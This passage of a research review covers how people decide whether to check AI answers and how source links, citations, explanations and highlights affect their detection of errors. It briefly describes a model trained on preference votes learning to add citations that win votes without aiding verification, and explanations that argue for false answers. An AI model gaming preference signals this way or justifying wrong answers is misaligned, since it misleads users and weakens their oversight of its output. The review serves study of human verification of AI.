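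Ten cents is a small incentive, and larger sums might have more effect. Both sets of experiments measured whether people asked for advice and what they answered, not whether they looked for evidence, so the results are better evidence about reliance than about checking.

### What people say makes them check

In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 16 academic researchers use AI tools for work they had already planned to do, such as finding or summarising papers. The participants thought aloud for half an hour, then answered questions about what they had done.

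Some participants reasoned almost exactly as the account describes. One noticed that a summary had named the wrong version of an AI model but let it pass because "it kind of doesn't matter". The same person checked where a dataset had come from, because the point of the task was to understand the dataset. Six participants noticed inaccuracies and accepted them without checking further.

Six others said they would put off checking information until they needed it for a paper, a thesis or other work. This can be efficient, since much of what people read while exploring a topic never gets used. But an unchecked claim may shape their thinking in the meantime, and they may forget they never checked it. Visani Scozzi and colleagues warn that people may never end up checking.

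Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, asked 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their experience with false but plausible AI answers. Of those who used language models, 38% said they always checked the output, 51% said they checked selectively and 11% said they never did. One explained, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%". A quarter of participants described deciding this way, based on the possible consequences of an error.

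The 38% figure for people who always check may be too high. In the YouGov survey of American chatbot users, only 1.4% said they always verified answers. Ryser and colleagues recruited through their university, LinkedIn and email, and their questionnaire included an example of a false answer, which may have made people more wary. Some participants said they checked everything but also admitted relying on AI summaries without questioning them.

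Three triggers come up in both studies, and each corresponds to part of the rule:

- *Stakes.* People say they check more for a thesis or a professional task than for trivia. A costly error raises *L*.
- *An odd-looking answer.* In the think-aloud study, bold statements without a reference, wording that didn't sound like the original author and lists that didn't match the source all led people to check. These are signs that *p* is high for this particular answer.
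- *Their own knowledge.* Two of the researchers checked claims because they thought the AI had attributed them to the wrong source. Knowledge helps a person notice an error, and it makes the check quicker and more likely to succeed.

Knowledge can also discourage checking. Some researchers accepted an answer because it mentioned authors they recognised. Lack of knowledge should both encourage and discourage checking, because beginners can't rule out an error, but their checks are slow and unreliable. One of Ryser and colleagues' participants said they were more likely to check when they couldn't judge an answer from their own knowledge. But people may check least on unfamiliar topics, where they most need to. Visani Scozzi and colleagues observed that researchers who were new to a topic often didn't check at all, and one admitted accepting information that sounded plausible.

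Both studies probably make checking look more deliberate than it is, because people can explain decisions they remember making but can't report the times when it never occurred to them to doubt an answer. Visani Scozzi and colleagues acknowledge that their think-aloud method missed most of the quick decisions not to check.

### Confidence and lack of time

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used AI at work at least once a week. The participants described 936 tasks and reported thinking critically in 59% of them. They mostly took thinking critically to mean making sure the work was good, for example by refining a prompt, testing code or comparing an answer with another source.

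People who were more confident that the AI could do a task were less likely to report thinking critically about it, with the odds falling by about half for each extra point on a five-point scale. People who were more confident in their own ability to do the task were more likely to report thinking critically, with odds about 30% higher per point. General trust in AI made no detectable difference once the analysis controlled for these task-by-task ratings. This suggests that people decide separately for each task, as the cost-benefit account would predict, rather than having one fixed attitude to AI.

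The survey can't show that confidence causes carelessness. AI is better at some tasks than others, and someone who is confident that it can fix the grammar in an email may be right to read the result less critically. People may also forget how carefully they worked.

Some participants said they hadn't thought critically because they trusted or relied on the AI (83 people), the task was trivial (55) or they had no time (44). Another 58 described difficulty inspecting the answer, for example because they didn't know the subject. Participants also said that AI reduced the effort of understanding information in 79% of tasks, but the effort of evaluating it in only 55%. If AI greatly reduces the effort of producing a first draft but only slightly reduces the effort of reviewing it carefully, the review becomes a larger share of the remaining work, and skipping it becomes more tempting.

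The experimental evidence that lack of time keeps people from checking is weak. In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some people 30 seconds per puzzle and others as long as they liked. The limit made people worse at the puzzles overall. But when participants opened the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 72.3% of the time with the limit and 74.6% without it, so a shortage of time can't have been the main reason they accepted wrong answers.

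Having more time doesn't automatically make people check more carefully, either. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 people to write an essay recommending a decision on a civic issue. Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes and worked from a set of documents of varying trustworthiness. They had access to a chatbot for the first third of the task, the last third, all of it, or none of it.

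Zhi and colleagues found that people who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays than those who started on their own when they had 10 minutes, but worse essays when they had 30. The extra 20 minutes helped people who started on their own a lot but hardly helped the others. With 30 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start also remembered less of the documents. The researchers didn't measure checking directly, but someone who hasn't absorbed the documents is less likely to notice when an answer misrepresents them.

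An employer who wants staff to check more can't rely on longer deadlines alone, because people who have left the thinking to AI may also need a reason to do it themselves.

### Is it reasonable not to check?

Skipping checks is often reasonable, though people probably do it more than they should. AI help can be useful even when it is unreliable. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access to one solved 71.0% when it would give the right answer and 31.5% when it would give a wrong one. The chatbot was wrong about half the time, so people with access averaged about 51%, slightly better than people without it. On these numbers, access would have raised scores as long as the chatbot was right more than 36% of the time. Everyday assistants do much better than that on ordinary questions. Marcoccia and colleagues agree that following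 AI advice is usually rational, and they chose questions the chatbot got wrong to rule out this explanation.

This shows that relying on AI can beat working alone, but not that it beats using AI and checking the answer. Whether checking is better depends on whether it saves more time than it takes. Better models weaken the case for routine checks. Oumi found that AI Overviews improved from 85% to 91% correct. With that improvement, a one-minute check that catches 80% of errors is worthwhile only if an error would waste at least about 14 minutes, up from about 8.

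If people respond to a more accurate model by checking less, they may miss more errors or fewer. Suppose 10% of answers are wrong, and a person checks half of the answers and catches 80% of the errors in those. She misses six errors in every 100 answers. If the error rate drops to 2% and she stops checking, she misses only two and does less work. If it drops only to 7% and she stops checking, she misses seven, which is more than before even though the model is better.

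#### People don't know the error rate

The calculation depends on an estimate of *p*, which people can get badly wrong. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, access to the chatbot raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Their confidence didn't fall significantly as the chatbot made more mistakes. In one of Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, access to AI raised average confidence from 30 to 76 while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%.

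Both experiments used chatbots that were far less accurate than the ones people were used to. Participants' confidence may have been reasonable for the assistants they use at home, but it suggests that people are slow to notice when they move from questions AI handles well to questions it handles badly.

Experience doesn't necessarily correct the estimate, because an error that nobody catches looks like a right answer. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's answers are wrong and a user notices one error in five. After 100 answers, she has seen two mistakes and may conclude that the error rate is 2%. She will then skip one-minute checks unless an error would waste more than 62.5 minutes of her time, when the true threshold is 12.5 minutes.

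#### Fluent answers seem more reliable

People also judge reliability by how an answer reads. Ryser and colleagues summarise earlier experiments in which people found fluent, well-structured answers more trustworthy whether or not they were accurate. References also raised trust, even when they were irrelevant or invented, although trust usually fell once people checked them and found the problem.

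Visani Scozzi and colleagues observed that chatbots often opened by paraphrasing the question, which made the rest of the answer seem relevant when it wasn't. One researcher was pleased by references only because they looked academic. A person who relies on such impressions may sensibly weigh the effort of checking against its benefits but start from too low a value of *p*.

#### Someone else may pay for the error

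The person who decides whether to check an answer often isn't the one who suffers if it is wrong. Suppose an employee can spend one minute checking a figure, and an error would waste an hour of a colleague's time. With a 10% error rate and a check that catches 80% of errors, the check saves the colleague 4.8 minutes on average. The company benefits from the check, but the employee loses a minute and may gain nothing.

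In a survey by Lee and colleagues, eleven people said that critical thinking wasn't part of their job. One of them used ChatGPT to write marketing campaigns and left the checking to others on the team. That can be a sensible division of labour, provided the others know that nobody has checked the text yet. Another respondent, a salesperson, had to meet a daily quota or risk losing the job, and so had little time to think about what the AI produced. Skipping the check may be quite rational for the salesperson, but a customer could receive a wrong answer without having agreed to that risk.

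## Do source links help people catch wrong answers?

Source links help people catch some wrong answers, mainly when the linked pages are accurate and people open them. But links also make an answer seem more reliable to people who never open them. Someone who asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together might open the linked page and find a warning that the answer left out, or might trust the answer because it has a link and take both medicines.

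Whether links reduce overreliance therefore depends on how many people open them. Suppose a link makes people who don't open it 3 percentage points more likely to accept a wrong answer, and people who do open it 30 points less likely. The link then reduces overall acceptance of wrong answers only if more than about 9% of people open it. In the AI Overview browsing records, people opened a link in about 1% of visits. The 3 and 30 are illustrative because experiments have measured the two effects on different tasks and in different units.

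### Reassurance from unopened links

The strongest evidence that links reassure people comes from *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025). In the study, a representative sample of 4,927 US adults saw AI-written answers. The answers covered nine search queries on subjects such as inflation, gun control and vaccines. Li and Aral randomly assigned who saw reference links, and whether those links were valid or invalid (for example, broken or invented).

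Links raised people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them with a friend, and invalid links raised both about as much as valid ones. This would be expected if few participants opened the links, since a broken link looks like a working one until someone opens it. The effect on trust was larger among people without a college degree. It was statistically significant for only three of the nine queries, those on inflation, police oversight and jobs replaced by AI.

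Participants who saw source links clicked more and spent longer on the results than those who saw AI answers without links. But across the AI conditions, people who trusted the answers more also clicked more and spent less time, so a click was not a clear sign of doubt.

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the number and relevance of citations affect people's trust in a chatbot's answers. In March 2024, 303 people each put ten questions of their own to a chatbot running on GPT-4 and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly assigned people to see zero, one or five citations. Some saw relevant citations, while others saw citations the system had found for someone else's questions.

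Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Most of the increase came from the first citation, and the difference between one and five could easily be due to chance.

Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations raised trust, but their evidence is fairly weak. After adjusting for demographics, they estimated that citations added 0.39 points to trust and that making them random took away 0.27. On the simplest reading, random citations raised trust by only about 0.13 points, which could be chance in a study of this size. A random citation may also look wrong from its web address alone, whereas an invented reference can look relevant. That may be why bad links did as well as good ones in Li and Aral's experiment but not in this one.

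Two studies suggest that links alone are little reason to trust an answer. Agnoli and colleagues found that AI Overviews with citations scored about the same on health questions as those without. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six chatbots on news questions and told them to cite their sources. The chatbots included at least one link in roughly 85% to 98% of responses, but how often a chatbot cited sources was a poor guide to its accuracy.

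### Does checking lower trust?

Ding and colleagues also recorded when people hovered over a citation, which displayed its web address. People did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations (9.8%), and 83 of the 197 people who saw citations did it at least once. More than half of the people with five citations checked at least one, compared with a quarter of those with a single citation.

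People gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked, but this doesn't show that checking lowered their trust, because nobody randomly assigned people to check. Distrust could just as well have led them to check. Ding and colleagues' starting point implies this, since they drew on the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means watching them less. Some questions may also have led people both to doubt the answer and to look at its source.

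When people checked random citations, they rated the answers 7.55 on average, close to the 7.73 for answers with no citations. The citations no longer seemed to reassure them, but this comparison has the same problem, since people who checked may have been more doubtful from the start. Ding and colleagues also found that people who had checked a random citation didn't trust the chatbot's later answers any less, though with so few checks, the researchers could have missed a modest drop. But someone who sees that a chatbot has cited an irrelevant page has good reason to be more careful with its next answer.

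### Accepting right and wrong answers

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether links protect people from errors, which trust ratings can't show. They gave 308 US adults eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. A fictional AI called Theta answered every question and was right on half of them. Its answers came with an explanation, three source links, both or neither, in random order. The links led to real, relevant pages, and the researchers asked participants not to search the web themselves.

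| What came with Theta's answer | People accepted right answers | People accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation only | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Source links only | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and source links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When answers came without an explanation, source links helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Links reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 10 percentage points and increased acceptance of right answers by about 6. The increase wasn't statistically significant on its own, but the difference between the two effects was.

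The comparison between the second and fourth rows is more relevant to everyday use, because chatbots usually explain their answers. When answers included an explanation, links raised the error detection rate only from 17.2% to 23.1%, so people still accepted more than three quarters of the wrong answers.

Links alone were best for catching errors, but they aren't necessarily the best design. Suppose Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment. They would have ended up with the right answer to about 69% of the questions with links alone, and 74% with links and an explanation. Accepting every answer would have given them 90%. People would probably rely more on an AI they knew to be this accurate, but the example shows how much under-reliance can lower people's accuracy when most of the AI's answers are right.

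Links reassured people in this experiment too. When Theta's answers came without an explanation, adding links raised people's confidence in their final answers from 4.55 to 5.50 on a seven-point scale if Theta was right, and from 4.92 to 5.43 if it was wrong. People opened links for only about a quarter of the answers that had them, so much of the added confidence probably came from links they hadn't opened.

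It isn't clear that this confidence led people to accept more wrong answers. People rejected 24.2% of wrong answers when they left the links unopened, compared with 19.5% when there were no links. People who skip links are probably less careful than average, if anything. Links may therefore make people feel surer without making them much more likely to accept an error, at least when they are asked to judge whether an answer is right. People glancing at a search page may behave differently.

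Every participant saw some answers with links and some without, which may have made a missing link more noticeable than usual. Twenty-nine people said they went against Theta's answer when it gave no sources. People who use a product that puts links in nearly every answer seldom see one without them.

Links may work better when they lead directly to the evidence for a claim. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations to the steps and results of the data analysis behind a chatbot's claims. Compared with no explanation, these citations led people to rate correct claims as more accurate and incorrect claims as less accurate.

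### What people gain by opening a source

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source, and 45 opened at least one for each of the four answers that had sources. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source rejected its answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open them. Those who opened a source also accepted right answers more often (81.7% compared with 74.8%) and spent about a minute longer on each question.

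These differences may overstate the benefit because people chose whether to open a source, and those who did may have been more careful anyway. If opening sources did cause the whole difference, and an AI is wrong 10% of the time, people who opened sources for 100 answers would accept about 1.3 fewer wrong answers and about 6 more correct ones. Much of the value of checking may therefore come from confirming correct answers that people would otherwise have doubted.

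Even after opening a source, people accepted 63% of the wrong answers, more than the 50% expected from tossing a coin. This is partly because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot test got right, so the wrong answers were tempting. But the sources were mostly accurate, so many people must have failed to find the relevant fact or to see that it contradicted Theta's answer.

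People did better in a smaller study that Kim and colleagues ran first, in which 16 people used ChatGPT while thinking aloud. One question was how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on every square. ChatGPT used the wrong board size, and one participant accepted its answer until they looked at the sources. Participants checked sources in 30 cases and ended up agreeing with a wrong answer in only four of them. But ChatGPT was right in many of the 30 cases, so we can't tell from this how often people caught errors. People also opened sources far more often with a researcher watching than in the online experiment (63.8% against 25.8%).

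People can spot some errors without opening a source. In the online experiment, three of Theta's twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People rejected 30.3% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves and 16.7% of those with consistent explanations. That gap is about as large as the one between people who did and didn't open a source, and noticing a contradiction takes less work. But only three explanations contradicted themselves, so the particular questions could account for some of the gap.

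#### Young people and medical answers

People might open more sources when their health is at stake. In *Will Gen Z users look for evidence to verify QA System-generated answers?*, Gayen, Demner-Fushman and Gupta (2025) ran a pilot study with eight summer interns. The interns read answers to eight health questions, on topics such as elbow pain, and chose what to do about each one. Each question had a different layout, with links after every sentence or at the end, with or without icons, and with pictures in different places.

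Only three interns consistently opened links, and they were the only ones who said they didn't trust the answers. None of the layouts significantly changed the interns' decisions. Gayen and colleagues think background knowledge, understanding and confidence in the answers drove the decision to look for evidence.

The three interns who kept opening links each made the best choice on five of the eight questions, while the other five interns averaged 3.2. One of those five interns opened 19 links for the first question and none for the rest, and got the lowest score. But with only eight people, these differences could be chance, and two of the three regular checkers also spent far longer on the task than anyone else. The researchers had written the answers from reliable sources, so the study measured whether people made good decisions, not whether they caught errors.

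#### When the source is also AI-written

A source is most useful when it is independent of the answer. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four AI search engines and ran the pages they cited through an AI-text detector. The detector classified about 16% of the distinct sources as AI-generated. These pages may be accurate, and detectors make mistakes. But if an AI-written page matches a chatbot's answer, both may contain the same error.

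### Four ways to show sources

Layout made little difference to the interns, but a larger study found that it changes how people explore sources. In *Seeing to Think?*, He and Liu (2026) had 372 people write a short essay arguing for a position on universal health care, social media regulation or gene editing, with help from an AI that searched the web. They randomly assigned each person to one of four layouts. The table gives the averages per person.

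| Layout | Where source details appear | Hovers over source cards | Times a person opened a source | Time reading sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsible list | Behind a button above the answer | 5.5 | 4.5 | 69 seconds |
| Hover card | In a card that pops up over a citation | 6.2 | 1.2 | 23 seconds |
| Footer | In cards at the end of the answer | 26.0 | 2.2 | 41 seconds |
| Aligned sidebar | In cards next to the sentences that cite them | 33.1 | 2.6 | 52 seconds |

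People with the sidebar or footer hovered over far more cards, though some of these hovers must have been accidental, because the cards were always on the screen. People with the collapsible list opened sources most often and read them for longest, perhaps because they saw the least without opening anything. People with the hover card, which showed a title, website and short excerpt on the spot, opened the fewest sources. A company that judged these designs by click-through rate would choose the collapsible list, even though it made sources the hardest to see.

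These numbers don't measure how often people would use each layout voluntarily, because participants had to cite at least four different sources and exchange at least four rounds of messages with the AI before they could submit an essay. They also had to watch a video about how to open the sources. Even so, they opened only a few of the roughly 26 citations the AI showed them on average.

A language model graded the essays on skills such as combining sources and judging the strength of evidence. As the AI showed more citations, scores in most layouts stayed flat or fell, but scores with the sidebar rose. The sidebar scores started lower, perhaps because the sidebar split people's attention. He and Liu estimate that the sidebar's overall score was 0.36 points below the collapsible list's at zero citations and rose by 0.02 points with each citation, so it would catch up at about 18 citations.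 Because these estimates are rounded, the crossing point could be anywhere from about 14 to 24.

The hover card had no clear overall advantage, but people who used it scored better at judging evidence as the number of citations grew. They also found the task more demanding. People with the footer showed no reliable change in scores relative to those with the collapsible list, and they added fewer citations to their essays after the fourth message. He and Liu suggest that looking for sources at the bottom of earlier messages was too much trouble.

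The sidebar looks promising for long research tasks with many sources, but the evidence is tentative. He and Liu didn't control how many citations people saw, which depended on what they asked and how long they kept chatting. They also tested many scores, which makes a chance finding more likely. A well-argued essay can still repeat a false claim, so the grades don't measure error detection. The layouts didn't significantly affect how much people trusted the AI.

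### Do people prefer answers with more citations?

AI companies often ask people which of two answers they prefer, then use the votes to train or compare models. If people vote for an answer because it has more links, companies have a reason to add links whether or not the links help people catch wrong answers.

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes on AI systems with web search. Users typed their own question, saw answers from two anonymous models side by side, and could vote for one. They tended to prefer the answer with more citations, with a coefficient of 0.209 in the researchers' statistical model. If two answers were otherwise equal, a one-unit advantage on the study's normalised citation scale would raise an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 55%.

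Miroyan and colleagues had a language model judge whether each cited page in about 800 conversations supported the claim it was cited for. Irrelevant citations were associated with winning votes almost as strongly as supporting ones (0.273 against 0.285). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. Users did seem to notice what kind of site an answer cited. They favoured answers that cited technology sites and community blogs, and were less keen on those that cited Wikipedia.

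Votes like these can't prove that people liked the citations themselves. More thorough answers may contain more citations of every kind, and people may have voted for the thoroughness. The result also seems to conflict with the finding by Ding and colleagues that people trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. This may be because people who see two answers side by side can compare the number of links, which isn't possible when rating a single answer.

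Experts are less swayed by the number of citations. *SciArena* (2025) collected researchers' votes on AI answers to scientific questions and found a much smaller preference for answers with more citations (0.039). The researchers favoured answers whose citations supported the claims (0.155) and tended to vote against answers with irrelevant citations.

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of these comparisons and found a preference for fewer citations, after controlling for each answer's length, amount of unique content and variety of sources. A typical increase in the number of citations (one standard deviation) lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while a typical increase in the variety of sources raised it by 1.8 points. Whether more citations help or hurt an answer on the same platform thus depends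 on the analysis, which suggests that the number of citations matters little to researchers.

Hou and colleagues found the same pattern in a second, much smaller dataset of 169 comparisons by people with PhD-level expertise. These judges also penalised answers whose citations didn't match the reference list, and a typical increase in mismatches cut an answer's chance of winning by 10.1 points. Four language models that judged the same answers didn't penalise mismatches as strongly, so a company that replaces expert voters with AI judges may lose this check on careless citation.

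Hou and colleagues recommend giving human judges clear criteria for assessing citations, along with tools that show the key passages in each source. Without that help, a model trained on votes from the public could learn to add links that make its answers more popular but no easier to verify.

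## Which form of evidence makes checking faster without hiding errors?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an AI's explanation improves people's decisions only as far as it lets them verify the answer. People check an answer faster with a short passage from the source than with the whole document, and they seem to catch about as many errors. They are faster still with the model's own explanation, but they accept more wrong answers.

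Suppose someone asks an AI when a bridge opened, and it answers "1937". If it also shows a sentence from a trusted encyclopedia giving the opening date, the person can verify the answer in seconds. An AI that judges a hotel review to be fake might instead highlight the words that most influenced its judgment. The highlights show something about how the AI reached its verdict, but real guests use the same words, so a reader still can't tell whether the review is fake.

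Fok and Weld listed 29 tests of AI explanations and looked for cases where a person and an AI together did better than either alone. By their count, the explanations allowed people to verify the AI's answer in five tests, and the team did better in all five. In the other 24 tests, the team did better in only three, and in those three it also did better when people saw just the AI's answer and a confidence score.

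The pattern may be a little less clear than it looks, because Fok and Weld judged which explanations allowed verification when the results were already public. Performing better than the AI alone is also a hard standard to meet, and a feature can help people without getting them to that level.

Some researchers compare useful explanations to solutions of puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check. But a failed check often proves less than a successful one. If the path an AI draws through a maze crosses a wall, there may still be another way out. If an AI says a bridge opened in 1937 and the passage it quotes doesn't mention when the bridge opened, the date may still be right.

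### The full text, three passages or an explanation

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, compared three kinds of evidence on the same task. They used a language model to extract five facts from each of three news articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. They also had the model write plausible wrong answers, and these seeded errors made up about 30% of the answers people saw. For example, one wrong answer said that a study of the capercaillie, a bird, took place in Alberta, Canada, when it took place in Scotland.

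Irons and colleagues randomly assigned 162 Americans to three equal groups. Participants marked each answer as correct or incorrect. One group had the full article as a searchable PDF. Another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the words of the question and answer. The third saw a language model's explanation of the answer, without the article.

| Average | Full PDF | Three passages | Model's explanation |
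|---|---|---|---|
| Time per judgment | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Accuracy of judgments | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Workload (0 to 20) | 11.6 | 9.7 | 9.5 |
| Trust in the AI that wrote the answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Confidence in own judgments (1 to 5) | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

Passages cut the time per judgment by 28% and explanations by 45%. Both also lowered workload, as measured by four of the six NASA-TLX questions. The differences in accuracy were small enough to be due to chance.

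The acceptance rates differed much more. About 70% of the answers were right, so a group that judged perfectly would have accepted that share. The passage group accepted slightly too few answers, and the explanation group accepted far too many.

#### Why average accuracy barely moved

The explanation group caught significantly fewer errors than the other two groups. Based on the averages, it caught about 40% of the wrong answers, compared with about 74% for the PDF group and 81% for the passage group.

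Average accuracy barely changed because 70% of the answers were right, and people who accept nearly everything also accept nearly all of the right answers. Someone who accepted every answer would have scored 70% and caught no errors.

Explanations seem to save little time for the number of extra errors people miss. For 100 answers like these, people would spend about 13 minutes longer checking with passages than with explanations, but would catch about 12 more of the 30 errors.

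Part of the result is probably due to how Irons and colleagues produced the explanations. They told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not, but they had actually prompted the model to justify the answer. When an answer was wrong, the model sometimes explained why anyway. Otherwise, participants read an argument for a false claim and had no article to check it against. The experiment is therefore good evidence against one-sided explanations, but weaker evidence against explanations from a model prompted to look for mistakes.

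The explanations raised participants' trust in the AI that had written the answers, but participants didn't trust the explanations themselves any more than other groups trusted the PDF or the passages. Irons and colleagues suggest that this effect could reinforce itself, as people who accept more answers conclude that the AI is accurate and then read less critically. The explanation group was as confident in its judgments as the other groups, so people apparently didn't realize they were missing more errors.

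These results apply to people who look at the evidence, because the researchers excluded responses from participants who hadn't opened it. Professionals who know the material and care about the outcome might also be harder to persuade than members of the public.

#### Answers that combine several facts

The type of evidence made little difference for short answers, such as a location or the technology a study used. It mattered more for lists and summaries, such as the threats to an animal or a study's main finding, which participants judged less accurately overall. On these, the PDF group was significantly more accurate than the explanation group. It was also more accurate than the passage group, but that difference could be due to chance.

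The capercaillie article shows why such answers are harder to check. According to the correct summary, leaving food out for predators cut nest predation from 53% to 22% and raised the number of chicks per hen by 130%. A reader has to confirm both results, which may be in different parts of the article. If the three passages she sees contain only one result, she can't tell whether the other is false or just missing from the passages.

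The passage group accepted fewer of the combined answers than the PDF group did, perhaps because people rejected what they couldn't fully confirm. The explanation group accepted far more than either of the other groups. Irons and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory, but it matters for everyday use because most chatbot answers combine several facts. A sensible design would show the passages first and let people open the full text at the right place when the passages aren't enough.

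### Highlighted reasoning

Highlights can also make checking faster while hiding errors. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) tested them on chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its final answer. In their method, the model highlights the key facts in a question and uses matching colours to mark where its reasoning uses them.

Sixty-three students each judged ten AI answers, with up to two minutes per answer. The questions were arithmetic word problems and reading-comprehension exercises. Some students saw the highlights, and others saw the same text without them.

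| Average | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Time per answer | 47.3 seconds | 62.4 seconds |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 54.8% | 72.2% |

Students checked answers about a quarter faster with highlights, but they accepted 45% of the wrong answers, compared with 28% without highlights. Their accuracy on right answers rose slightly, but scores varied so much between students that this gain could easily be due to chance. Their accuracy on wrong answers fell by three times as much, which is less likely to be due to chance.

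Nguyen and colleagues point out that models are usually right, so highlights should still make people's judgments more accurate on average. By their numbers, this holds whenever the AI is wrong less than about 25% of the time. If it is wrong on 100 out of 1,000 answers, highlights would raise the share of correct judgments from about 78% to 82%, but people would miss 45 errors instead of 28. That makes highlights a poor choice when a missed error does much more harm than an unnecessary doubt, as it would for someone checking a medicine dose.

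Highlights probably mislead because they show where a fact came from but not whether the model used it correctly. For example, if a question says a shop has 12 boxes of 8 pens, a model might add 12 and 8 instead of multiplying them. The highlights would correctly link both numbers to the question, but the answer would be wrong.

#### Highlights that help people redo the steps

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, randomly assigned 125 people to see solutions to school maths problems in one of four formats. People who saw a diagram of how each quantity led to the next detected 85.6% of errors and took 57.9 seconds, while those who saw plain text detected 73.5% and took 64.7 seconds.

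Another format kept the written reasoning and added coloured highlights similar to those that had misled the students. People who used this format detected 80.6% of the errors. But it also listed the known quantities beside the solution and showed one step at a time, which made each calculation easier to redo.

The task may also explain part of the difference. Participants had to identify exactly which step was wrong, which gave them a reason to look at every step. The problems also came from a pool of 450 wrong solutions and 50 right ones. The study is therefore much better evidence that these formats help people find errors than that people can use them without rejecting correct work.

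### Tying each claim to evidence in papers

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested a much more detailed display of evidence. The tool splits a chatbot's answer and the research papers behind it into separate claims, then matches them. Users can see which claims in the answer have support, which don't, and which claims in the papers the answer left out. Few other verification features show omissions.

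The researchers analysed results from 26 NASA scientists and engineers, who edited two AI-written drafts of about 300 words on Mars exploration. One draft summarised four papers, and the other defended a paper against likely criticism. Each person used PaperTrail for one draft and, for the other, a simpler interface that showed the source passage when the user clicked a highlighted sentence.

PaperTrail lowered people's trust in the language model from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale, but it didn't measurably change how much they edited the draft. On a scale where 1 means the person left the draft untouched, the average was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without it. People were about equally confident in their work with both interfaces and reported the same workload. They rated PaperTrail less usable (4.48 against 5.05).

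Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that people doubted the text but didn't have the time or energy to act on their doubts. The researchers had advised participants to spend about 20 minutes on each draft, and over half mentioned time pressure. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". Some also complained that the system was slow and the screen cluttered.

Yet the researchers measured how many words people changed, not whether the changes were improvements, so the study doesn't show that PaperTrail failed to help people catch errors. Correcting one wrong number affects that measure far less than rewriting a paragraph for style. With 26 participants, the study could also have missed a modest change in behaviour.

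PaperTrail also showed evidence for the chatbot's answers, not for the draft. To check a sentence in the draft, a participant had to ask the chatbot about it, inspect the claims in the reply and then make any correction in the editor. A version that marked unsupported claims in the draft would be a fairer test of whether this kind of evidence changes what people do.

### Supplying evidence or supplying a verdict

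When a tool shows a passage, people have to compare it with the claim themselves. If they rely on a wrong verdict from the tool instead, they skip the comparison that would reveal the error.

The Google DeepMind study *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this difference most thoroughly. Its AI fact-checker took a sentence that Google's Gemini model had written, searched the web, selected verbatim quotes, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers showed different parts of this output to nine groups of people who were checking the same sentences. A tenth group had no help from the fact-checker, and all ten could search the web themselves.

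The main analysis covered 280 sentences for which the fact-checker's verdicts had low confidence. Only 60% of those verdicts were correct, so these sentences are a hard test of whether the fact-checker's help misleads people.

- *Search results and selected quotes.* When the fact-checker's hidden verdict was right, people who saw this evidence were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When the verdict was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5%, a difference that could be chance.
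- *Quotes, reasoning and verdicts.* People did even better when the verdict was right, at 86%. But when it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people without help.
- *Two opposing cases.* People who saw one full argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate did about as well as those without help. Jain and colleagues think they may have ignored both.

Quotes with search results were the only kind of help that raised people's accuracy when the AI was right without lowering it when the AI was wrong. They were also the only kind that significantly improved accuracy across all 280 sentences.

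In a later round, quotes no longer made a significant difference on the hard sentences, and the full output with verdicts and confidence scores made people less accurate. The participants came from the same pool but had more practice, and their accuracy without help on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. A feature that helps new users may therefore do little for experienced ones, or even reduce their accuracy.

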